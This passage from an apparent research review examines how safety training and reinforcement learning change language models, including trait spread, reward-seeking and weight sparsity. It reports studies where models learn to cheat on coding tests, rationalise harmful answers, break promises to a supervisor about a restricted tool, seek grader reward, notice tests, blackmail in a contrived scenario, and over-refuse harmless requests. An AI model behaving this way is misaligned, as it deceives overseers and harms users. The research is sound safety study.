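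A word list does not separate the effect of a word from the effect of its position. "I", for example, may score highly only because it is common at the start of a refusal. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) corrects for position by subtracting the average divergence at the positions where a word occurs. Many of the differences also have little to do with safety. *EOPSA* (2026) classifies the tokens at which a model diverges from a safer teacher. Safety-related classes made up 29.0% of these tokens and 48.3% of the KL divergence, or 2.3 times as much divergence per token as the rest. More than half of the divergence was in function words and other tokens that the paper regards as stylistic noise.

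### Models that reason before answering

Most of this evidence comes from short replies. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer, so whether it refuses could be determined much later in the response.

In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately moved the point where the model decides whether to comply. Their model first assesses the user's intent, then writes "comply" or "refuse", and then replies. They trained it with GRPO on multi-turn conversations. In one version, the model earned a reward if its final decision matched the known nature of the conversation and a reply followed.

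Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct originally responded safely 59.9% of the time, averaged over five benchmarks. The new format alone raised this to 66.3%, and training raised it to 90.4%. The trained model also refused 20.4% of the harmless requests in one test, up from 10.0%.

Training changed the token distributions throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, and the difference shrank during the reply. Removing the decision line did more damage than removing the assessment. Training only the tokens up to the decision preserved the model's safety but made it refuse harmless requests somewhat more often. These results fit Young's account well, since the change moved with the decision instead of staying in the first few tokens.

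Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, found an even wider change. They fine-tuned reasoning models on examples of safety reasoning, then applied GRPO with separate rewards for identifying harmful intent, avoiding harmful content, keeping the answer consistent with the reasoning, and being useful. On safety prompts, divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the response, while on general prompts it stayed low. But the comparison covers both stages of training, so the supervised stage may account for much of the change. Like Qi and colleagues' measurements, these are averages by position, so they can't show how many positions changed within one response.

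*Beyond SFT* (2025) hints at what reinforcement learning does later in the reasoning. It ran a base model, an SFT model and a reinforcement learning model on the same text and compared their entropy at words such as "wait" and "but". On safety prompts, the reinforcement learning model had the lowest entropy at these words, meaning its predictions were the most certain. The comparison doesn't show whether the choice of word there affected the answer.

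Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested how early in the reasoning the choice between refusing and complying is settled. They studied four open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. For each prompt, they sampled eight chains of reasoning, cut each one at several points and generated eight final responses from every cut. They measured how undecided the outcome still was with 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals after a cut. This is 0 when all eight responses agree and 1 when they split evenly. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2. If each cut led to the same outcome 94% of the time, the expected average with eight responses per cut would be about 0.2.

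They also looked for places where the reasoning changed from favouring refusal to favouring compliance, or the reverse. Between 15% and 34% of the chains contained such a change. They generated 100 responses from before and after each change, and found that 71% to 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. Most came when at least 95% of the responses already agreed. The significant changes usually moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested, so the reasoning sometimes contains real decision points.

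The outcome was partly predictable even earlier. A simple classifier using the model's internal state at the first reasoning token predicted, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, whether the model would refuse. The token itself was almost no help in predicting this. It isn't clear which stage of training produces this early signal, because the study didn't compare the models with their base versions.

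### How this compares with RLVR

| Training | Text compared | Where the trained model differs most |
|---|---|---|
| SFT and preference training (Qi and colleagues) | harmful answers | the first few tokens |
| GRPO with an explicit decision (Ma and colleagues) | assessment, decision and reply | the assessment, especially near the decision |
| SFT, then GRPO with safety rewards (Sun and colleagues) | responses to safety prompts | high throughout |
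| RLVR with DAPO (Meng and colleagues) | the trained model's solutions to mathematics problems | the start, with large changes scattered throughout |

In both safety training and RLVR, the change is often largest at the start of the response, and a fixed opening of a few words can reproduce much of its effect. But in RLVR, position in the response poorly predicts where two models will differ, and recovering DAPO's gain on the AIME required swapping hundreds of tokens per response. A model can make a mistake at any step of a mathematical solution, whereas once it begins a short refusal, it usually completes it.

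The measurements also differ. In the mathematical studies, "sparse" means that few positions in a response changed, while in the safety studies it usually means that the average change fell off after the opening. A closer comparison would train one base model with the same algorithm for safety and for mathematics, then count the divergent positions in its own responses to both kinds of prompt.

### Early decisions and shallow values

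Before a model writes anything, it has already processed the whole request through all its layers, so deciding within a few tokens whether to refuse doesn't show that its values are shallow. In Ri and colleagues' experiments, the signal that predicted refusal was weak over most of the request and rose sharply near its end. An opening "I cannot" could follow from a careful assessment of the request or from a crude reaction to a few alarming words, and the divergence by position could look the same either way.

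Safety training has to teach a model both when and how to refuse. The base models that were given the start of a refusal needed little training in how to refuse. A model that began every response with "I cannot" could have the same divergence profile on harmful requests as one that judged each request well. Telling the two apart requires testing them on harmless requests that look dangerous and harmful requests that look innocent.

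Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*. They argue from causal interventions that models often reject harmful requests without really understanding them, which would explain why models fail to reject requests phrased indirectly or deceptively. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* tries to measure how much of alignment is superficial, meaning that a model could acquire it just by restyling its tokens. Both papers study what the model has learned, which we can't determine from where in the response training acts.

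A model's failure to switch to refusing after it starts to comply is more relevant, since it shows that the disposition to refuse doesn't extend to that situation. This could reflect weak values or a lack of training examples. Training on 256 recovery examples succeeded, which favours the second explanation, although Lyu and colleagues found that this kind of training transferred only partly to harmful text later in a reply. Long deliberation doesn't show that a model's values are deep either, since most of the reversals that Ri and colleagues found in the reasoning didn't change the answer.

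## How does training spread traits that the reward does not name?

Reinforcement learning also changes properties of a model that the reward never refers to. An automatic check of a mathematical solution tests only the answer, but a habit such as agreeing with the user can still spread if it is more common in the responses that pass than in those that fail. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) calls this trait hitchhiking and compares it with the work of Dmitry Belyaev, a Soviet geneticist who bred silver foxes for tameness alone. Within a few generations, the foxes also had spotted coats and floppy ears.

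### The Price equation

Suppose every response has a score *s* for some trait, such as 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level, T, is the average score of the responses the model would write. Let ω be a response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before it. Averaged over responses from the model before the step, ω is always 1, because the new probabilities must sum to 1.

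To get the new trait level, we weight each old response's score by ω. If the step also changes the scores themselves, by Δs, the trait level changes by

ΔT = E[ω(s + Δs)] − E[s]

where E is an average over the old model's responses. Since E[ω] is 1, E[ωs] − E[s] is the covariance between ω and s, so

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

This is the Price equation, which George Price developed in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next. The covariance, called the selection term, is positive if the step favours responses with the trait. The second term, transmission, measures how the score of the same response changes. It is zero for any trait readable from the text, since a flattering response is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It may be nonzero for a trait inside the model, because training can change how the model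 represents a concept.

Take a trait that appears in 20% of responses. Responses with the trait earn a reward of 1 in 60% of cases and the others do so in 40%, which makes the mean reward 0.44. Suppose a training step multiplies each response's probability by

ω = 1 + 0.5(R − 0.44)

For responses with the trait, ω averages 1 + 0.5(0.6 − 0.44) = 1.08. Their share rises from 20% to 21.6%, a gain of 1.6 points. For a trait that starts in a share *p* of responses, the same calculation gives

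ΔT = 0.5 × p(1 − p) × (0.6 − 0.4)

| Responses with the trait before the step (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 2.5 |
| 99 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0 |

The factor p(1 − p) measures how much the trait varies between responses. It has the same form as the factor that makes confident token choices slow to change.

The selection term depends only on how a trait varies between responses to the same prompt. The probabilities of all responses to one prompt sum to 1, so ω averages 1 for each prompt separately. If a model recommends seeing a professional in every medical answer and in no programming answer, the selection term for that habit is zero, even if half of all its answers contain it.

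The equation follows from the definition of ω, so no experiment can refute it. It would also hold for SFT or for random changes to the weights. It yields a prediction only if we assume that ω rises with the reward. Reinforcement learning should then amplify dispositions that already vary between samples, and rarely change those that the model always or never shows. The assumption can fail because of the spillover described earlier, which also affects responses to prompts that were not in the batch.

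A low starting rate delays a trait's spread, and an extremely low one usually prevents it. Repeating the step in this example would take the trait from 20% to 50% in about 14 steps, and from 1% to 50% in about 48. Even from one in a million, the formula gives fewer than 150 steps, but it assumes that every batch contains the trait at exactly its expected rate. In practice, a trait this rare would almost never turn up, like the one-in-a-million solution discussed earlier, so its growth would usually never begin. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* similarly argues that exploration determines which motivations the reward ever evaluates.

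*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to show how a trait that is rare at the start of training can still take over. The model compares reasoning that aims at reward with behaviour that earns reward without thinking about it. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more diverse training has to be for it to take over, but enough diversity can make up for the difference. Presumably this is because training reinforces a general strategy in every environment, but reinforces a narrow habit only in the environment it suits. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* (2026) also emphasises the starting point, and describes the dynamics as "rich-get-richer".

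### From responses to tokens

Soubki and colleagues treat each response as a whole. The link to tokens below is an inference from their equation and the earlier measurements, not one of their results.

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. So ω is the product of the tokens' own ratios, rₜ, where each ratio is a token's probability after the step divided by its probability before. A position where the step changed nothing has a ratio of 1 and drops out. For a small step, the selection term is approximately a sum over positions:

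Cov(ω, s) ≈ Σ E[ Cov(rₜ, sₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the expected trait score of the finished response given its first *t* tokens, and the inner covariance is over the tokens the model might write at that position. Young's formula for the harm gradient has the same form.

Suppose a model begins its reply with "Right" half the time and "Actually" half the time, and that only "Right" leads to flattery. If a step raises the probability of "Right" to 0.52, the ratios of new to old probability are 1.04 and 0.96, and their covariance with flattery is 0.02. The rate of flattery rises by two percentage points, even if no other distribution changes. As with forking value, the position would contribute nothing if the model were certain of its opening or both openings led to the same amount of flattery.

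Most of the change in a trait should therefore come from the uncertain positions that training changes, if the choice of token there affects the trait. Cross-sampling supports this for accuracy, where a small share of the tokens accounted for the whole gain. But a trait such as a warm tone could come from slight shifts at hundreds of positions. Most comparisons of next-token distributions cover whole training runs, so they don't show how the changes from a single training step are spread across positions.

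Nobody seems to have tested this by cross-sampling for sycophancy or honesty. The experiments below on beneficial traits, rewarded misbehaviour and reward-seeking score whole responses or final actions, and none appears to have measured which token positions changed.

### Following a wrong hint

Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation in a setting small enough to calculate every term exactly, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. A hidden quality score determined how often an action earned the reward. The trait had no effect on the reward, but the researchers varied how common it was among high-quality actions. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait spread when it was more common among high-quality actions and declined when it was more common among low-quality ones. A trait that no action has cannot change in this setting, however strongly it would have been connected with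 reward.

They then trained a real model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the hints were right, from 10% to 90%, and trained other models without hints. To measure sycophancy, they gave each model 512 questions with two different wrong hints and checked how often its answer followed the hint.

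Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. For models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, changing the hint in the test had almost no effect. With four options to choose from, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no more informative than a random guess.

The researchers estimated the selection term from the probabilities of sampled responses before and after each update. Summed over the 100 updates, the estimates came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition, on a scale where 1 means always following the hint. Because the equation must hold, the close match shows that a few samples are enough to estimate its terms, which is useful for monitoring a training run. It doesn't let us predict which traits will spread, and the researchers likewise describe the equation as a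 way to account for changes rather than forecast them.

It is also debatable whether this is hitchhiking, because a small model that is bad at arithmetic gets more answers right by copying a hint that is usually correct. Following the hint isn't part of the reward criterion, but it helps the model earn the reward, whereas floppy ears did nothing to make a fox tamer. This seems more like a learned shortcut than a trait that spreads only because it accompanies something useful. The prompt also asked for a single letter, so the response consisted almost entirely of one choice, and we can learn little from the experiment about traits that build up over thousands of tokens.

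A second experiment tracked traits inside the Qwen3.5-2B base model. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break down the model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. They picked five features that were most active in correct solutions to school arithmetic problems, five that were most active in wrong ones, and five with no connection to correctness. They trained only the layers after the one where they measured the features, so that the transmission term was zero.

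Over 20 GRPO steps, the features linked to correct solutions generally became more active and those linked to wrong solutions less active. Most of the change happened in the first three to five steps. The unrelated features stayed close to their initial levels. For each step, the estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98.

A feature's score was its highest activation anywhere in the response, so this experiment doesn't show where the changes occurred. Longer responses also have more chances to reach a high value, so a change in length could account for part of the result. Because the researchers only considered features active in at least 10% of responses, they didn't test whether training can spread rarer ones.

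### Which pressures cause the change?

The selection term combines all the reasons why responses with a trait became more likely. For example, flattery may have become more likely because it earns more reward on the same prompts, or because it spread from training on different ones. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common. The paper tests TSD on several models and reinforcement learning pipelines. It argues that identifying the pressures behind misaligned traits would let developers address the cause, and that measurements would help settle a discussion that now relies mostly on qualitative arguments. TSD describes how often a trait occurs, not where in a response training acts.

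Soubki and colleagues suggest that developers who know which trait they want to suppress subtract λs from the reward, where s is the trait's score and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the worked example, a λ of 0.2 would lower the average reward of responses with the trait from 0.6 to 0.4, the same as that of the other responses, so the trait would stop spreading. But how well the penalty works depends on how well s measures the trait. Penalising what a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by confining the updates from detected cheating to parameters that they later remove.

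### Spreading good traits on purpose

OpenAI has tried to use the spread of traits to make models better behaved. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) created realistic conversations that test fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in twelve domains that include health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for scoring the response. The team then compared two models trained with the same amount of compute, one on OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data alone and the other with 5% of that data replaced by these conversations.

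On new conversations of the same kind, the beneficial-trait model scored 0.607 and the baseline 0.406. It also did better on 44 of 53 separately developed evaluations of deception, cheating, safety and health advice, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30, and the model did significantly worse on three. It was also harder to push towards bad behaviour with hostile prompts or harmful fine-tuning.

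Training rewarded these traits directly, so we would expect gains on similar conversations. The transfer to other domains is more informative. In one version, the 5% consisted only of health conversations, yet the model improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of cheating in code and of deception in the chain of thought.

Direct selection on programming responses can't easily explain this, because the two models had the same training data apart from the health conversations. Updates on those conversations must have changed the probabilities of responses to other prompts. In the Price equation, this spillover is part of the selection term, so a positive term doesn't show that the reward favoured the trait on the prompts where it spread.

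Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that broad traits drive a model's behaviour in many domains. As evidence, they compared alignment scores across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average correlation between evaluations was only 0.107, but one shared component explained 28.2% of the variance, compared with 15% to 21% expected by chance. This is modest support, and traits that correlate across models may not correlate across a single model's responses, which is the correlation that matters for selection.

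In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) attempted a replication with public models and their own data. Training GPT-OSS-20B for 100 GRPO steps improved the traits in new domains, raised the model's scores on alignment benchmarks and made it more robust to hostile personas. The effects were much weaker in two newer models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Inkling-2-Small.

Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data weren't good enough for these models and that the models had less room to improve. The second explanation fits the Price equation. With the reward difference in the worked example, a good trait that appears in half of responses gains 2.5 points per step, while one that already appears in 95% gains less than 0.5. The replication doesn't show which explanation is right.

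### Rewarding misbehaviour

A stronger test of the prediction is to reward something that earlier training has almost eliminated. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, did this with gpt-oss-20b. They first gave the model character training, using synthetic documents, SFT and reinforcement learning to teach it to follow a short constitution whose rules included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded the model for breaking these rules.

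One experiment rewarded models for answering harmful requests, but only when the requests were rewritten as mathematical problems. In the model without character training, 60 steps raised the share of harmful answers to these rewritten requests from 8% to 82%. The character-trained models refused them at first, but gave harmful answers 60% of the time after 60 steps and were about as harmful as the model without character training after 120. Rewarding them for following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the increase further, but the rate still reached 65%.

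This is evidence against a strong version of the prediction. A behaviour that a model seems never to show can become its usual behaviour within 120 steps if the reward for it is strong enough. However, a test of limited size can miss a behaviour that occurs in one response in several hundred, and training used many rollouts, so some of them may have included it by chance. The training data also included borderline requests, which the model may have found easier to start complying with.

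A rough calculation shows why a low starting rate gives little protection. When the rate of harmful answers rises from 8% to 82%, the odds of a harmful answer increase about 52-fold. If the odds grow by the same factor at each step, a model that starts at 1% instead of 8% reaches 82% only about 33 steps later. But the delay in the experiment may have had another cause, since character training without the rule against harm slowed the change about as much.

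The models also differed in a trait that the reward for harmful answers did not name. By the end of training, the character-trained models argued in 92% of cases that their rules didn't cover the request before giving a harmful answer. One reasoned that a shiv, an improvised knife, is "just a small weapon". After the same training, gpt-oss-20b argued this in 34% of cases, and its reasoning often gave no justification.

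Selection could explain the difference. In a model that has learned a rule, reasoning that finds an exception is more likely to end in the rewarded answer, so reinforcing the answer also reinforces that reasoning. A model that has learned the rule less strongly depends less on such reasoning to reach the answer. Khursheed, Morris and Roger didn't measure the covariance between the reasoning and the reward, which would confirm this explanation.

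The other experiment trained models in programming environments where cheating could earn the reward. gpt-oss-20b's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. The character-trained models also learned to cheat on such tasks, and continuing to reward them for following the constitution did not reduce the cheating.

Some effects of character training survived. The character-trained models still cheated less than gpt-oss-20b on single-turn writing tasks, which are unlike the programming environments. After training on the harmful requests, their rate of lying on a separate test barely rose compared with gpt-oss-20b's. But further training often weakened the preference for American companies that the models had also learned from the constitution, although that preference has no obvious connection with answering harmful requests or cheating at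 programming.

### Does reinforcement learning make models seek reward?

A model may do what its developers want because they want it, or because it expects the grader (the automatic process that scores its responses) to reward it for doing so. When the grader rewards exactly what the developers intend, both dispositions get the same reward, so selecting on reward can't favour either. To tell them apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changed what models believed about their graders.

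They made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on synthetic documents such as news articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a feature *f*, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The grader gap is the difference between the copies in how often their responses have the feature:

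grader gap = rate of f when the grader rewards f − rate of f when the grader rewards the opposite

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers put these beliefs into training documents because a capable model might recognise a statement in the prompt as a test. They checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each version sided most strongly with the party it was trained to please.

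They then tested checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. For neutral features, such as whether the model writes a loop or a more compact list comprehension, the average grader gap rose over the run. The trend was stronger in some of the 14 programming evaluations than in others. Gaps between two authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little.

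Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but then it couldn't finish the task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task (%) | Documents say the grader rewards honesty (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
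| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at about the same 87% rate before it had seen any documents, so its ordinary behaviour matched its behaviour when it believed that the grader cared only about finishing the task. The early checkpoint already had a small gap, which fits the idea that training amplified an existing disposition. But we would need a measurement from before reinforcement learning began to know where the disposition came from.

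Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect. In a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat, the average gap on list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. A second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less, according to *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). Redwood had judged that this model learned to cheat less thoroughly than the first.

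Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a project for a training course, applied the same approach to it and found no such growth in reward-seeking. This is one small replication, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning inevitably produces the o3 trend.

The two training runs differ in ways that could matter. Olmo goes through SFT and preference training before RLVR, and OpenAI's run was probably larger and more varied. If *Physics of RL* is right that diverse training favours reward-seeking, a narrower run should produce less of it.

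RLVR has changed a related disposition in the same family of models, the tendency to mention that they might be in a test. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) measured how often checkpoints do this in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*. The rate was about 1% during pretraining, rose substantially in SFT, fell sharply in preference training and rose again in RLVR. It roughly doubled between two 32B versions that differ only in about three extra weeks of RLVR. The trait was present before RLVR made it more common, as we would expect from the Price equation, but the study doesn't show whether responses that mention a test also earned more reward.

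### Dispositions from supervised fine-tuning

If reinforcement learning mostly amplifies dispositions that a model already has, earlier training must supply many of them. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, by Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, provides evidence for this. The team fine-tuned a pretrained model on Gemini's SFT data and found that pretraining and SFT seem to account for most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties. The tests included 50,000 anonymised user prompts and a task in which models could cheat on a timing script. Automatic raters checked for each behaviour, but many of the cases they flagged in the user data were probably false positives.

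The team had expected a different result. They warn against applying it to other model families and note that it may change in later versions of Gemini. The experiment shows that SFT is enough to produce these properties, but it doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning could also produce or strengthen them. In the o3 checkpoints, for example, safety-relevant behaviour changed a great deal during reinforcement learning.

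SFT can introduce a disposition more easily than RL because the example responses come from outside the model, so a trait that appears in none of the model's own samples can still appear in every training example. This fits the earlier finding that SFT more often favours tokens that the base model gave low probability.

The trait may not be visible in the examples, however. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studies three traits that Gemini has after SFT alone: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. Removing examples that show an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. Date confusion and blackmail came largely from the teacher model that wrote the example responses. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses removed these two traits, while dropping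 the prompts did not. Negative emotion depended less on the teacher.

This makes it harder to separate the effects of SFT from those of reinforcement learning. Engels and Nanda point out that a developer could give a teacher model a behaviour through reinforcement learning and then pass it on to later models through SFT. Someone who studied only the later model would attribute the behaviour to SFT, even though it originally came from reinforcement learning.

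## Can the change be located inside the model?

If training changes a model's predictions at only a few positions in a response, that doesn't necessarily mean it changes only a few parts of the model. If it did change only a few parts, a disposition acquired in training would be easier to find and perhaps to remove.

A transformer passes every token through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes for a token in these layers are called activations, and those from the last layer determine the logits. Each layer has several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. A circuit is a group of such components that together perform a task. The activations differ from token to token, but the weights are the same at every position. So the claims that reinforcement learning changes few tokens, few weights or few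 circuits each require separate evidence.

### Copying a trained model with a small adapter

In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül and colleagues tested how small a set of added weights could reproduce the effect of reinforcement learning. They froze the base model and gave it a LoRA adapter, the same kind that ReasonMaxxer uses. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W:

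W′ = W + BA

The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. A weight matrix with 1,536 rows and columns has about 2.36 million entries, while B and A at rank 8 together have 24,576, or about 1% as many.

The trained model first wrote responses to 100 randomly chosen problems. The researchers then adjusted the adapter to bring the base model's next-token distributions on this text as close as possible to the trained model's. With rank 32 on the four attention matrices in each layer (query, key, value and output), the adapter matched the trained model's accuracy on MATH-500 and GSM8K for all four pairs of models. It had between 0.27% and 0.49% as many parameters as the base model. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, they also tried smaller ones:

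| Model | Parameters in the adapter | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | none | 23.3 |
| Trained with GRPO | none | 49.2 |
| Base with adapter, rank 32 | 8.7 million | 49.5 |
| Base with adapter, rank 16 | 4.4 million | 49.2 |
| Base with adapter, rank 8 | 2.2 million | 48.7 |
| Base with adapter, rank 8, output matrices only | 0.7 million | 48.2 |

With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, which is too large to rank the adapters. The results do show that a very small adapter is enough for most of the gain.

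The researchers conclude that the adapter captures the whole change in the model's distributions, but they report only accuracy. Accuracy on MATH-500 is fairly easy to match, since a fixed two-token opening also matched it for Olmo. The adapter also learned by copying a trained model, so the experiment shows that a small set of weights can represent the change, but not that training those weights could produce it without a model to copy. ReasonMaxxer is better evidence that it could, because it trained an adapter of the same rank on the base model's own responses.

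The smallest adapter, in the last row of the table, changed the attention output matrix in all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. At 24,576 parameters per layer, that makes 688,128, which is the size the researchers give for this adapter. It is therefore misleading to infer from this row, as they do, that training acts almost entirely through the "output layer". Changing one layer's output also changes the input to the attention heads in the next layer, which may then attend to different tokens even though their own weights are the same. This weakens the researchers' suggestion that the base model already attends to mostly the right tokens.

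### A small edit can act at every token

An adapter of rank 1 shows why the number of weights says little about the number of positions. At each position, it adds

b × (a · h)

where h is the list of activations entering the matrix and a and b are fixed lists of numbers. The product a · h measures how strongly a certain pattern is present in h. If the pattern appears only when the model has just finished a calculation, the adapter acts only there. If the pattern is equally strong everywhere, the adapter adds the same numbers at every token. It has the same number of parameters in both cases. Even in the second case, the change in the output may look sparse, because equal changes to the logits hardly affect confident predictions.

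*A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) reports a real example of the second case. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B finished its reasoning on only one or two of the 500 MATH-500 problems and scored 15.4%. Syed then fine-tuned only the weights with the largest gradients, between 140 and 139,750 of them, on the model's own correct answers. Accuracy rose to between 39.0% and 45.5%. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights gave 16.3%.

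The gradients were largest for weights that multiply an almost constant activation in each of the first three layers. Changing those weights therefore amounts to adding the same numbers at every token, and adding three fixed lists of numbers to the unedited model worked just as well. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, and the model's main problem was that it didn't end its responses, so reinforcement learning on harder tasks may work differently. But the experiment shows that editing a tiny share of the weights can affect every token in a response.

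### How many weights change?

Ordinary reinforcement learning is free to change every weight. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after it, counting a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. By this measure, 68.5% to 96.0% of weights were unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% after SFT. (They count DPO and similar methods as reinforcement learning.)

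Reinforcement learning changed 14% of the weights in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which is about 94 billion of 671 billion. The changes were spread over almost every weight matrix in similar proportions, except for the layer normalisation weights, which hardly changed. So they don't point to a particular layer or component.

The changes to each matrix had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, yet a rank-32 adapter also succeeded. These results can both hold because rank counts every independent direction, however little it matters. For example, changing only the diagonal of a matrix with 1,536 rows and columns alters 0.07% of its entries but produces a change of full rank. Most of the directions in the measured changes may have little effect on accuracy, and the adapter may also reach the same accuracy through different changes.

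To test whether the changed weights are enough, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs with all the other weights frozen. In the run with PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps, the restricted model scored 72.2% on MATH-500 and the ordinary one 69.8%. They describe the two models as nearly identical, with 90.5% of weights the same. Most of that match follows from the setup, because the frozen weights had barely changed in the ordinary run. Only about 20% of weights were free to change, so the 9.5% that measurably differed amount to nearly half of the trained weights.

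The researchers' search for the cause bears on the earlier question of whether SFT changes a model more because of the method or because of where the responses come from. For the weights, the source of the responses seems to matter more. SFT on a model's own correct responses left about 90% of weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar responses left less than 8% unchanged. Adding a KL penalty to GRPO made almost no difference. These comparisons can't settle the question because they use different models and settings, and the researchers didn't measure how many token positions changed.

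### Changes too small to store

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this sparsity comes from rounding. The models store weights in bfloat16, a format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so storing the weight erases any change smaller than half that gap. The earlier study also used a fixed tolerance, which hides changes to small weights that bfloat16 does record. Near 0.0005, the gap is about 0.000004, so a weight can move two steps, or 1.5% of its value, and still count as unchanged.

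Zhu and colleagues therefore counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was exactly the same. The table gives some of their results.

| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B base | SFT on mathematics and code | 0.6 |
| The resulting SFT model | GRPO on mathematics and code | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-8B base | DAPO on mathematics | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO on mathematics | 91.7 |
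| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO on mathematics (DeepScaleR) | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO on mixed tasks (ProRL) | 38.4 |

Across all the models studied, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged. The contrast with SFT remains, but more than 60% of the weights changed in the two ProRL models, which had unusually long and varied training.

When the team raised the learning rate, making each update larger, the sparsity largely disappeared. They take this as evidence against Mukherjee and colleagues' view that most weights receive no gradient. But the two accounts are more compatible than this suggests, because familiar responses probably lead to small updates, which rounding hides.

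Rounding can't be the whole explanation, because the training software keeps more precise running totals, in which small updates in the same direction would add up. Zhu and colleagues propose that the structure of the pretrained model steers the updates. Each weight matrix has principal directions, along which it affects its input most. The researchers found that reinforcement learning mostly avoids these directions, while SFT mostly changes them. Reinforcement learning confined to small weights outside the principal directions closely followed an ordinary run, while training only the principal weights gave the worst results.

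The location of the changes was also fairly consistent. The team compared one layer across five models trained from the same base with different data and algorithms. Of the weights that changed in at least one of two models, 55% to 60% changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues also found more overlap than expected by chance across different random seeds, data and algorithms.

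If which weights change depends more on the base model than on the task, then training for honesty and training for mathematics could change much the same weights. A list of the changed weights would then reveal little about what the model had learned, so it would be a poor way to find a disposition.

### Attention heads and reused features

Attention heads are a more natural unit than single weights, because researchers can switch off a head and see what the model can no longer do. According to Akgül and colleagues, *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) found that reinforcement learning works through a small number of heads that emerge during training. This finding is compatible with changes to almost every weight matrix, because many of those changes may have very little effect.

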